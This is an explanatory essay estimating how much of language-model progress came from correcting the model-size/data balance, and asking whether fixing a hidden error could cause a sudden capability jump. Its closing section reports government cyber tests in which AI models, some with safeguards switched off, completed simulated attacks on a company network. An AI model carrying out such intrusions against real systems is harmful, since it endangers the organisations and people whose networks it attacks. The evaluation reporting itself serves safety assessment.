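The nanoGPT speedrun has a log of every change, so anyone can sort its gains by type. No such log exists for the large models that companies have built since 2012, so researchers have estimated the total gain from better training, then tried to work out how much of it came from each known improvement, including the Chinchilla correction.

### Estimating the total from published models

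Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used test results from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. The results measure how well each model predicts standard collections of text, mostly Wikipedia articles. The team started from the Chinchilla loss formula and let each parameter and each token count for more as the years passed:

L = E + a/(N × e^(gt))^α + b/(D × e^(ht))^β.

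Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are yearly growth rates. If h is 0.9, a model trained on 1 billion tokens does as well as one from the year before trained on about 2.5 billion. Compute is proportional to N × D, so what a unit of compute can achieve grows at a yearly rate of g + h.

The team tried about 90 versions of this formula. In the preferred one, g is about 0.06 and h about 0.9, and the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3). Halving about every 8 months from 2014 to 2023 amounts to a 22,000-fold gain. Training compute grew about a million-fold in that time.

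This method can't isolate the effect of single innovations, so Ho and colleagues estimated the gain from the Chinchilla correction separately. They found a 1.75-fold gain for models the size of GPT-2 and a 4-fold gain for models the size of PaLM. A 2- to 4-fold gain equals 8 to 16 months of progress at their measured rate. The whole 22,000-fold gain equals about 115 months, so the correction accounts for 7% to 14% of it. If growth in compute also counts as progress, the correction's share falls to between 3% and 6%.

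Their estimate of how much compute the correction saves is rough. They took the lowest loss the 2020 formula predicts for each compute budget and calculated how much compute it would take to reach that loss according to the 2022 formula. But different teams fitted the two formulas to different text, so the comparison mixes the effect of allocation with other differences between the experiments.

### Whitfill's objection

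The 22,000 figure is also open to doubt because the formula assumes that every developer in a given year has equally good methods. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this is false, and that developers choose how much data to use partly based on how good their methods are.

Suppose one company has much better methods than its rivals and can beat them with a modest amount of text. Its records will show a small dataset and a surprisingly low loss. A statistical fit that omits the difference in methods will underestimate how much data matters. It will also overestimate how much of the general improvement came with the passage of time, which the formula uses to represent better methods. The bias reverses if the companies with the best methods also gather the most data.

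Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 93% a year when better methods were paired with smaller datasets (a correlation of −0.5) and 16.5% when they were paired with larger ones (a correlation of 0.5). These estimates depend on how much the simulated companies differ from one another.

There is some evidence that Ho and colleagues' estimate of progress is too high. In controlled experiments, where the method stays fixed, the data exponent β is about 0.37, but in their fit it is 0.04. The rate of progress is a ratio with β in the denominator, so Whitfill estimates, as a first pass, that the fit overstates progress about ninefold.

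A ninefold error in the yearly rate would shrink the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold, because the error applies to the exponent. Researchers have directly measured larger gains even on tiny models, so the true bias is probably much smaller than ninefold. Ho and colleagues attribute the low β to the range of model sizes in their data. Whitfill also accepts that the two figures could differ for many reasons besides selection bias.

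Newer estimates still vary widely. Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 paper, collected them in a February 2026 article for Epoch AI and found values from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300 a year. Ho's best guess, which includes training after the main run, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

### Rebuilding the total from experiments

Experiments avoid Whitfill's problem because the researcher decides which model gets which method. Gundlach and colleagues used experiments to try to reconstruct the 22,000-fold gain. They first published their paper in November 2025, and the figures here come from a later revision except where noted.

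Researchers started with a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain SGD | 1.67 |
| A newer way to represent word positions | 1.44 |
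| A newer function inside each layer (SwiGLU) | 1.17 |
| A newer learning rate schedule | under 1.05 |

The gains overlapped. Testing four old components separately implied that putting them all back would reduce efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but when the team put all four back at once, the actual factor was 1.33. The team compares this to a Model T engine, which would run worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts don't fit it. Testing one old component in an otherwise modern model can therefore make its modern replacement look more valuable than it was.

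The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at this scale. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs raises the total gain to about 76 times, which is still nearly 300 times too small to explain the measured progress.

Gundlach and colleagues therefore looked for gains that grow with scale, using models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Reducible loss fell with training compute C as C^−0.093 for the modern Transformer, C^−0.089 for a Transformer with the old components and C^−0.067 for the LSTM. Most of the improvement in the exponent came from replacing the LSTM with a Transformer, and the newer components added little. Extending these trends to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gives the following breakdown.

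| Source | Gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers sized by the 2020 rule | 352 times | 72% |
| From the 2020 rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The shares have to be calculated with logarithms because the gains multiply. Without the rebalancing, the total gain would fall from 3,360 to about 910, a loss of 73%. Without the Transformer, it would fall to about 10, a loss of 99.7%. These percentages add up to more than 100%, so they can't both be shares of the total. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The rebalancing gain is ln 3.7, or 1.31, and the total is ln 3,360, or 8.12, so rebalancing supplied 16% of the total on a scale where every doubling counts the same, whenever it happened.

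The total is much less certain than it appears in the table. The Transformer line is extrapolated to about 100,000 times the compute used in the experiments, and the LSTM line must be extrapolated further, since an LSTM would need over a thousand times more compute to match the Transformer. Changing the difference between the two slopes by a quarter in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860. If the 3.7 stays fixed, its share falls from 21% to 12% across that range.

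The LSTM's slope may partly reflect tuning. The team tuned the learning rate for each type of model but kept the batch size and most other settings fixed, and they found little earlier work on how LSTMs scale. They say that better settings could narrow the gap or change the slopes. In 2017, retuned LSTMs outperformed newer designs. If retuning improved the LSTM's results here too, some of the 352 would be due to tuning rather than the Transformer.

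The comparison with the older estimate also mixes different start dates, since Gundlach and colleagues count from 2012 and Ho and colleagues from 2014. Gundlach and colleagues say that a gap of only 6.5 times remains between their 3,360 and the earlier 22,000. At Ho and colleagues' rate, however, eleven years of progress would come to about 93,000, which leaves a gap of nearly 28 times.

Still, the central finding is plausible and changes how to read the other estimates. A developer who switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only bought more chips would appear to make steady algorithmic progress, because the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with compute. The first version of the paper, which covered progress through 2025, estimated a total gain of about 21,400 times, but only 155 times for a developer whose compute stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications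 of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. MIT FutureTech's summary of that version, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, concludes that much apparent progress in algorithms may come from growth in compute. The gain from rebalancing also grows with compute.

Data from published models can't easily show whether gains depend on scale. In their later work on 38 benchmarks, Ho and colleagues had too few starting models across different amounts of compute to test this.

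### Where the 3.7 comes from

Nobody measured the 3.7-fold gain from rebalancing in an experiment. Gundlach and colleagues calculated it by assuming that the Chinchilla loss formula is true and that developers followed the 2020 rule exactly. They write the rule as

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27.

At 1.3 × 10²² operations, this gives a model with 50 billion parameters and 43 billion training tokens. Under DeepMind's original coefficients, such a model has a reducible loss of 0.526. The compute that a perfectly allocated model needs to reach a reducible loss of R is

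5.4 × 10¹⁹/R^6.5,

which comes to about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations. Dividing 1.3 × 10²² by that gives 3.7.

Two inputs make the result too high. DeepMind's original coefficients overstate the penalty, and Gundlach and colleagues put the full budget into a formula where only about half of it belongs. At 10²¹ operations, their version of the rule gives 7.7 billion parameters instead of 4.68 billion. The next table shows how the 3.7 changes with these inputs. The shares are calculated with the total held at 3,360.

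| Calculation | Model size under the 2020 rule | Gain from rebalancing | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 50 billion | 3.7 | 16% |
| Budget halved first | 30 billion | 2.2 | 10% |
| Corrected coefficients | 50 billion | 2.3 | 10% |
| Both changes | 30 billion | 1.5 | 5% |

Keeping the total fixed is right because the team derived 352 from it. Their experiments and extrapolation gave a well-allocated Transformer an advantage of about 1,300 over the LSTM, and they divided that by 3.7 to get the advantage of a Transformer sized by the 2020 rule. If the gain from rebalancing was less than 3.7, the gain from the Transformer was therefore more than 352.

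Developers also didn't follow the rule exactly. At GPT-3's budget, the published formula gives a gain of 11, but GPT-3's actual size and training data give only 3.0 with the same coefficients and 1.6 with the corrected ones. For the other large models of the period, the corrected gains range from 1.1 to 2.9. The 3.7 figure looks reasonable next to these only because it applies to a budget 24 times smaller than GPT-3's, where following the rule did less harm. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which rule many developers used, and say that the calculation does not prove what caused past progress.

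A factor of 2 seems a better central estimate. It would make rebalancing's share of the 3,360 about 9%.

### Better data as the main source

The breakdown above leaves out better training data, which some researchers think was the largest source of progress. Beren Millidge makes this case in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), arguing that recent years brought few big algorithmic advances, chiefly reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and that better data contributed far more than most other advances.

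In the article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho largely agrees. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of 10 times a year would make the later model's training about a million times as efficient. Their designs don't look different enough to explain that. Developers have also moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text and text written by other models. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the compute, though that figure overstates the savings because it leaves out the compute used to train BERT itself. Ho also notes that models improved in the year before the article without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than gains that depend on scale do.

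*Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes the most direct test. Patel and Han trained small models with each combination of training recipe and text collection from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer data gave a gain of 12.0 and newer recipes a gain of 3.7. (This 3.7 has nothing to do with rebalancing. The experiment searched for the best model size in every case, so it excludes that gain.)

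The separate gains of 12.0 times from newer data and 3.7 times from the newer recipe multiply to 44. Patel and Han report that the two together gained 1.57 times a year, which is only about 15 times over six years. They describe the two sources as mostly independent because adding their separate effects predicts benchmark scores well, but the gains overlap a lot when measured in compute. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for 92% of the combined gain if the newer data is added first and 52% if the newer recipe is added first.

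The result may not hold for large models. Patel and Han suggest that small models gain more from clean text because they have less room to store anything else. Forethought cites a paper that found that filtering helped less as compute grew, until unfiltered data worked best. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² operations in which most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of one another, though the researchers claimed a factor of 10 for their own new collection.

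Estimates also depend on the choice of test. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 and Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 3,360 are both based on how well models predict text, while Patel and Han used benchmarks. Training on educational web pages can help a model answer exam questions without helping it much to predict Wikipedia. The choice of training data can still affect prediction tests. Ho and colleagues cite a case where adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text cut a model's loss on Wikipedia articles by about 0.39.

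Even a large error about the contribution of data would change rebalancing's share very little. If better data multiplied the 3,360-fold gain by another 12, the total would be about 40,000-fold, and a twofold gain from rebalancing would account for 7% of it instead of 9%.

### The innovations nobody tested

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes also thinks that learning methods improved slowly. Byrnes credits them with less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. The estimate multiplies a factor of about 3 for mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5 for the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2 for everything those tests omitted.

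On this view, developers had roughly the right settings all along, except for the balance between model size and data. Byrnes suggests that they corrected it only in 2022 because the error did little harm until models became very large, and because finding it took many expensive training runs. If rebalancing was worth a factor of 2 and the other methods a factor of 10, rebalancing made up 23% of the progress in learning methods since 2018, measured on a log scale and excluding the Transformer.

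One critic replied to the post that Gundlach and colleagues tested only six innovations, while the field has produced more than 40. The critic listed many from DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, including new ways of storing earlier text in memory and of predicting several tokens at once, and estimated that the Muon optimizer alone was worth a factor of 2. A co-author of the paper answered that these methods are important but fall outside the period the paper covers, which ends in mid-2023.

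That answer supports the paper's accounting of the earlier period, but it doesn't help anyone who uses the paper to judge progress since then. However, we can infer little about the combined effect of the missing innovations from their number alone. Thirty changes that each gave a 5% gain would multiply to a factor of 4.3. If they overlapped as much as the four components that Gundlach and colleagues recombined, the factor would be only about 1.4. The value for Muon also looks too high, since comparisons with a well-tuned AdamW found a factor of 1.1 to 1.4.

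Mixture-of-experts designs are a more serious omission. Gundlach and colleagues credit them with a constant factor of 2. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute, reaching 7 at 10²² operations in one and 20 at 10²⁰ in the other. Replacing the factor of 2 with 7 raises the 3,360 to nearly 12,000 and lowers the share of a twofold rebalancing to 7%.

The same reply also cites Gopher, a 2021 model that matched the 2023 models Pythia and Cerebras-GPT on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, with roughly a tenth of the compute. The reply presents this as a sign of unpublished methods at DeepMind. Byrnes thinks data could explain it equally well, because DeepMind trained Gopher on about 20 times as much text from books. Either way, Gopher matched them despite being about four times too large for its compute budget, while Cerebras-GPT followed the Chinchilla rule. So something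 else about Gopher's training was worth far more than the factor of 2 that its bad allocation wasted.

### A range for reallocation's share

The evidence suggests that correcting the balance between model size and data accounted for about 4% to 16% of measured progress from 2012 to 2023, with a best guess of 8%. The low end assumes that the correction gave a 1.5-fold gain, which is 4% of a 22,000-fold total gain on a logarithmic scale. On the same scale, a twofold gain is 7% of that total, or 9% of a 3,360-fold total. The high end is Gundlach and colleagues' own calculation.

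Reallocation would account for a much larger share of measured progress over a shorter period that includes the correction. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8 months, a twofold gain equals 8 months of progress, or 22% of the three years from 2020 to 2023. Reallocation accounts for none of the progress in the years after developers had adopted the new rule.

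The share also depends on what counts as reallocation. Retuning the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 gave a gain of up to 2.6-fold, and Ho and Berg estimated that the move to reasoning models gave about a tenfold gain. The table adds both to a twofold gain from rebalancing. Including them also raises the total, because Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rates of both old and new models and left out reasoning, so their estimate contains neither gain.

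| What counts as reallocation | Gain from reallocation | Total gain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size and data | 2 | 3,360 | 9% |
| Tuning as well | 5.2 | 8,700 | 18% |
| Reasoning models as well | 52 | 87,000 | 35% |

The 18% is close to an upper limit because it is calculated as if every developer started with settings as poor as GPT-3's. The 35% is harder to defend because reasoning models were mainly a new method. If their tenfold gain counts toward the total but not toward reallocation, the share is 7% without tuning and about 15% with it.

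All of these totals are incomplete. Ho and colleagues exclude improvements made after the main training run, and they don't separate out the effect of longer passages, which they estimate could be 10% to 60% as large as the yearly gain from better methods. None of the totals include the money saved by serving a smaller model. They also omit what Patel and Han consider the main value of work on model design, letting developers train very large models without the run breaking down. A design change that does this may save no compute at small scale but still make a much larger compute budget usable.

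Most of the text collections that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same scrape of the web, so their 12-fold gain came partly from reallocation and partly from new ways of filtering. Nobody has measured how much each contributed, which is the most important gap in the evidence. If reallocation accounted for only a third of the gain on a logarithmic scale, it would have contributed a factor of 2.3, slightly more than the Chinchilla correction.

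## Whether correcting a hidden error could cause a sudden jump

Past corrections of misallocated compute account for a modest share of AI progress, but an error that nobody has found yet could be larger than any of them. The argument that fixing one could cause a sudden jump has four premises:

1. Developers can waste most of their compute for years without noticing.
2. A single correction can recover most of that waste.
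3. Developers can apply the correction to their largest models almost immediately.
4. The gain is enough for the models to do important things that they couldn't do before.

If only the last premise failed, the jump would show up on a capability scale and change little else.

### Whether developers overlook large errors

Much of the debate about sudden jumps uses human evolution as its main example. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, and humans then became far more capable quickly by evolutionary standards. If small changes to the brain could produce that gain, small changes to an AI system might produce a similar one.

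Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered this argument in a 2018 essay called *Takeoff Speeds*. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for doing science, designing technology or building up knowledge over generations. Simple changes might have made them much better at all three, but evolution had little reason to favor those changes. AI developers do select for usefulness, so they should pick up such changes as they go, and usefulness should rise fairly smoothly. (Christiano's smooth path is still very fast by ordinary standards. He expects the world economy to double in four years before it first doubles in one.)

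Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could become dangerous abruptly, objected in a 2021 exchange with Christiano. He agreed that direct selection for general ability should change the shape of the curve somewhat, but denied that this makes it smooth. He argued that human evolution shows a small change to a chimpanzee-like design can add ability in many areas at once, and that AI researchers might come across a similar change. He also argued that having 95% of the ideas behind a technology doesn't give 95% of its effect. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, added only a few ideas to earlier work, yet it played far better than expected from the trend.

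AlphaGo is a weak example of a hidden error. A commenter on Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* attributes AlphaGo's leap to a sudden increase in investment, which is different from finding a better use for the same resources.

Ngo (2020) objected in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that researchers could also miss something simple for a long time, as evolution may have, either because nobody thinks of the improvement or because the field dismisses it. Ngo's example is the long neglect of neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*. While researchers look in the wrong direction, an overhang builds up, meaning a stock of improvement that somebody could release quickly. Ngo gave only a 30% probability to the claim that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to AI systems.

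Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the important difference is what evolution selected for, not how well it optimized. Even a poor optimizer should make smooth progress on what it selects for. Shah compared this to a physicist who studies abstract algebra late and learns it fast. Their knowledge of algebra jumps, but their knowledge of physics, which they were working on all along, does not. Shah also doubted that less insight leads to more jumps, since nuclear weapons were a jump that came from a deep new understanding of physics.

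The Chinchilla correction supports Ngo's view that experts can miss simple changes. Developers had been trying directly to get better models from their budgets, and the fix was to choose different values for model size and the amount of training data. But the size of the gain fits Shah's view better. Correcting the large models of the period yielded a gain of 1.1 to 2.9 times, far below the 26-fold gain needed for an extra year of progress beyond the trend.

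Competition probably helps to keep such errors small. If every developer wasted enough compute to leave a 26-fold gain available, a rival who chose the right settings could match the best model with 4% of the compute. An error that large in model size would be hard to miss, because companies build models of many sizes. Even in 2022, LaMDA used several times more text per parameter than its competitors. An error in something all developers copy, such as shared software or a standard training recipe, could last longer.

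### Jumps in other technologies

The history of technology shows how often progress has jumped. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a search through 37 technological trends for "large, robust discontinuities", meaning advances that clearly departed from the earlier trend and were worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. The search found ten events that caused such a discontinuity.

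| Event | Change | Likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | About 4 times faster than the fastest liners | Planes finally had the range |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | From about 14 hours to 24 minutes for a long flight | A missile with that range has to be very fast |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Over 2,000 times the effect per weight of the best earlier explosives | New physics, huge spending and a critical mass |
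| Paris Gun, First World War | Shells reached 25 miles up, compared with about 1 mile before | Perhaps a new military aim |
| A new superconductor, 1987 | Worked at over 90 kelvin, compared with about 30 before | A new class of materials |

The transatlantic flight shows most clearly how unused progress can build up. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, but only for hundreds of feet. If it had had the range to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds. Planes kept getting faster while their range was too short, so the record for crossing speed reflected years of improvement all at once in 1919.

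The Paris Gun comes closest to a pure reallocation. Its designers gave up accuracy and explosive power for distance. Grace suggests that such a gun had been possible for some time but hadn't been worth building. The superconductor case is closer to correcting a mistaken rule. Physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, but two years after the first surprising material appeared, the record was around 125 kelvin. However, Grace doesn't claim that the theory delayed the search.

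These jumps counted as centuries of progress partly because the earlier trends were slow. The *Great Eastern*, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it, represented roughly 400 years of progress in ship size. AI improves so fast that a 26-fold gain in compute represents only one year. The 400-year figure also depends heavily on the choice of trend line. If ship sizes were already accelerating, as seems likely from the data, the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of the trend.

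AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) explains that the team chose trends that seemed likely to contain large jumps. About 32% of these trends had at least one large, robust discontinuity, so that figure is something like an upper limit for trends in general rather than an estimate of the chance of a jump in a typical technology.

Sempere tried to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and judging each one after a quick look at its history. Twelve of them (24%) had a big discontinuity. Sempere guessed that a third of these, or about 8% of the sample, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. The sample is broader, but the judgments are more subjective. Sempere then raised the estimate to 30% for AI, without using a formal method.

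Large discontinuities accounted for only about 14% of total progress across the trends. Grace found 4.6 discontinuities per trend for features of products, such as the size of a ship, compared with 0.7 for everything else. This difference fits Christiano's argument, since people usually put less effort into improving a single feature than into improving a product's overall value. By analogy, a narrow AI skill should jump more often than general usefulness.

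Neither of the two AI trends in the study had a jump of ten years or more. But the best chess programs were four or five years ahead of their trend around 2007 or 2008, and in 2012 the image classifier AlexNet was a few years ahead of a very short trend. Both jumps would pass the one-year test, though that doesn't show whether a corrected misallocation caused them.

Smooth benchmark records can also hide large improvements. Greenblatt points out in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* that researchers often stop improving a result once they have beaten the record. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a neural network, was a major advance that later image classifiers depended on. Yet the paper that introduced it lowered the best error rate only from 4.94% to 4.82%. Later researchers achieved the rest of the gain in small steps.

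One reply to Greenblatt was that similar incentives will probably still lead many people to compete for tiny gains as AI approaches human ability. Another was that filling in the curve with small steps doesn't prevent a jump. Both replies can be true. Greenblatt's argument weakens the evidence that individual improvements are small, but the habit it describes also spreads their effects over time.

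### The size of a single correction

Training compute for notable models has grown about fourfold a year. A correction with a compute-equivalent gain of g therefore gives a developer as much as

12 × ln g / ln 4

months of ordinary growth in compute. A twofold correction is worth six months. It's worth less in overall progress, because models also improve through better methods and data. On the capability scale that combines 38 benchmarks, growth in compute supplies only about two-fifths of yearly progress.

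| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Months of compute growth | Months of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting Gopher's size | 2.0 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Correcting MT-NLG's size | 2.9 | 9 | 4 |
| Correcting a model ten times too large | 5.6 | 15 | 6 |
| Reasoning models, mainly a new method | about 10 | 20 | 8 |
| A sudden jump | about 26 | 28 | 12 |

A jump also takes more extra compute when ordinary progress is faster. The figure of 26 comes from a trend of 0.55 units a year. If progress is now twice as fast and extra compute still helps as much as before, a one-year surplus requires 26², or nearly 700, times the compute. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the rate of progress roughly doubled from April 2024. But the 0.55 trend already includes part of that faster period, so the requirement is probably between 26 and 700 times the compute.

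An error that grows with scale could eventually become large enough that correcting it would cause a sudden jump. If developers had kept following the 2020 rule for model size, correcting it at a budget of 3 or 4 × 10²⁆ operations would have been worth as much as having about 26 times the compute. Budgets growing fourfold a year would take nearly five years after Gopher to reach that level. But by then developers would have had to build models with more than 50 trillion parameters, and pay to run them, without anyone trying a smaller one.

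Ngo generalizes this idea. If insight and compute are substitutes, steady growth in compute smooths out the effect of occasional discoveries, but if they are complements, a later insight can be applied with more compute and causes a bigger jump. Ngo guessed that AI had moved toward the second case. The scale-dependent gains measured since then fit that guess, although many came from very small experiments.

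Making several corrections together could also produce a large gain. Five independent corrections that each gave a twofold gain would together give a 32-fold gain. If they overlapped as much as the four components that Gundlach and colleagues recombined, however, the combined gain would be only about 2.2-fold. It could be well above that, because errors in unrelated settings may overlap less than parts of one architecture do, but in most cases the product of the separate estimates is an upper limit.

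The loss also has a floor, which limits how much a correction can improve a model's predictions of text. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, Gopher's loss was about 2.00, of which 1.82 was irreducible. No correction could have removed more than the remaining 0.18, and fixing the model's size removed 0.02. At 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a well-allocated model has only about 0.08 of reducible loss left, and even a 26-fold gain would remove less than half of it. The same limit doesn't apply to what the model can do, because further training can teach it to use what it has learned.

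### Applying a correction at full scale

A correction to the main training run doesn't help models that already exist. The developer has to train a new model, which can take months, and rivals may be committed to their old plans. PaLM, released just after Chinchilla, was still far too large for the amount of compute used to train it.

This delay doesn't rule out a sudden jump, because the definition used here allows about one model release cycle. DeepMind needed only one new run to apply its correction at Gopher's full budget, and the new model was also smaller and easier to run. The opposite error would be harder to fix, because the developer would need enough suitable hardware to serve a larger model.

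Large runs also go wrong in ways that small ones don't. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers whether a laboratory that stopped increasing its training compute could later catch up at once. According to the paper, a run of 10²⁸ operations would probably go better if the laboratory had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. The same probably applies to a big change in training settings. Yandex ran into such a problem when it raised its learning rate.

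Techniques applied after the main training run can spread much faster. Epoch AI lists a rough estimate by Davidson and colleagues that each such technique usually gives a compute-equivalent gain of 5 to 30. The top of that range is above 26. But these gains apply to particular tasks, and most of the techniques are new methods rather than corrections of mistakes. A hidden mistake in how developers use finished models would be the easiest kind to correct everywhere at once.

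### Feedback from automated research

AI systems that do AI research could turn a modest correction into something larger. One way to study this uses a number called the returns to software research, r. If total research effort so far is R and training efficiency is A, the model assumes that

A ∝ R^r.

When r is 1, doubling all the research ever done also doubles efficiency. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of chips, and that the speed of research is proportional to A. Each doubling of R then takes

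2^(1−r)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last, and progress keeps accelerating until the model breaks down. If r is 0.8, each takes about 15% longer.

In this model, a correction that doubles A also doubles the speed of all later research, even when r is below 1. Corrections that reduce the compute needed to run a model would also speed up research. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size, so the same chips could have run about four times as many copies of it. On Cotra's square-root estimate, four times as many AI researchers would make discoveries about twice as fast.

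Real research is far from this simple model. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering at leading companies about 1.6 times as fast, but overall AI progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the work and researchers also need compute to test their ideas. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which suggests that AI's effect on overall progress has become much larger.

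Estimates of r range from below 1 to above it, according to Anson Ho's article for Epoch AI. Ho argues that two errors push these estimates in opposite directions. Many use an outdated, low figure for software progress, which makes r too low. They also credit research with gains that partly came from running the same methods on more compute, which makes r too high. Ho expects a shortage of compute to slow the feedback, but still gives about a 15% chance of something as extreme as a 100,000-fold gain from software in one year.

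AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* is more skeptical, noting that feedback loops are common but rarely move fast or far enough to dominate everything around them. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) The rarity of runaway feedback was a reasonable starting point before AI did much research, but METR's measurements at Anthropic are now more relevant evidence. They show a large acceleration spread over many months. In this model too, a correction made by automated researchers would mostly speed up later progress.

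### Smooth loss and abrupt success

Even a modest improvement can look sudden when a task requires a model to get everything right. In 2022, researchers mostly at Google described abilities that were absent in small language models and present in large ones, and called them emergent. In 2023, a team at Stanford argued that many of these abilities seemed to appear suddenly because of how researchers scored the tests. If an arithmetic test gives credit only when every digit is right, a model's score can stay near zero and then rise quickly, even though the model is improving steadily on each digit.

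The mathematics is simple. If a correct answer has n tokens and the model's average loss on those tokens is L, the chance that it generates all of them correctly is

exp(−n × L).

For a 30-token answer, a loss of 0.1 per token gives the model a 5% chance of getting every token right, and a loss of 0.023 gives it a 50% chance. The rise from 5% to 50% looks like a new ability, although the typical probability the model assigns to each correct token has risen only from about 90% to 98%.

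The same formula shows that scoring alone can't turn a small correction into a large jump. If this loss falls with compute as fast as the reducible loss in the refitted Chinchilla formula, a twofold correction would raise a 5% chance of success to 7%, a 26-fold gain would raise it to 19%, and reaching 50% would take several thousand times the compute. On some tasks the relevant loss surely falls much faster than average, so real scores can rise more steeply, but those tasks would also respond strongly to ordinary growth in compute.

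Whether a threshold matters depends on the task as well as the score. A system that makes a mistake on 10% of steps gets through about ten steps on average before the first mistake. At 5%, it gets through about twenty. Ngo describes research showing a similar effect in human culture, where small improvements in how accurately people copy a skill let it survive through many more generations. When an AI system works alone, one bad step can ruin the whole attempt, but people can usually correct its mistakes along the way, which makes its usefulness rise more smoothly.

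In a test of computer hacking, average progress rose by about a third from one model to the next, but only the newer model could take over the whole network. The UK's AI Security Institute ran both through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 and became the first model to finish the whole attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts.

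The institute's next result was even more abrupt. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that security experts had reviewed and that had no deliberately planted way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

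The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, the institute switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. These conditions limit how far the result applies to real companies, but they don't explain why one generation failed and the next nearly always succeeded.

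Other tests of the same models show a large but less abrupt improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by a security company, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on attacks against real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

On a separate set of complete attack scenarios, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%, so the older model could already carry out some difficult attacks. The change on Zero Energy may also have been somewhat smaller than it looks, because 12 successes in 12 attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%.

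OpenAI has not published the cause of the improvement, so nobody outside the company can say whether a corrected misallocation contributed. More compute, better training data, new methods or more reinforcement learning could each have produced it. Cyber abilities were also already improving quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute had cut its estimate of their doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 months, and that newer models then beat that projection.

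According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute sees hacking skill increasingly as a by-product of general improvements in programming and independent work, rather than something developers train for directly. If so, Christiano's argument allows hacking skill to jump, because developers select for general usefulness, which can rise smoothly while an ability they aren't targeting rises fast. Such a narrow skill can still be dangerous, so smooth progress in overall usefulness would be only partly reassuring.

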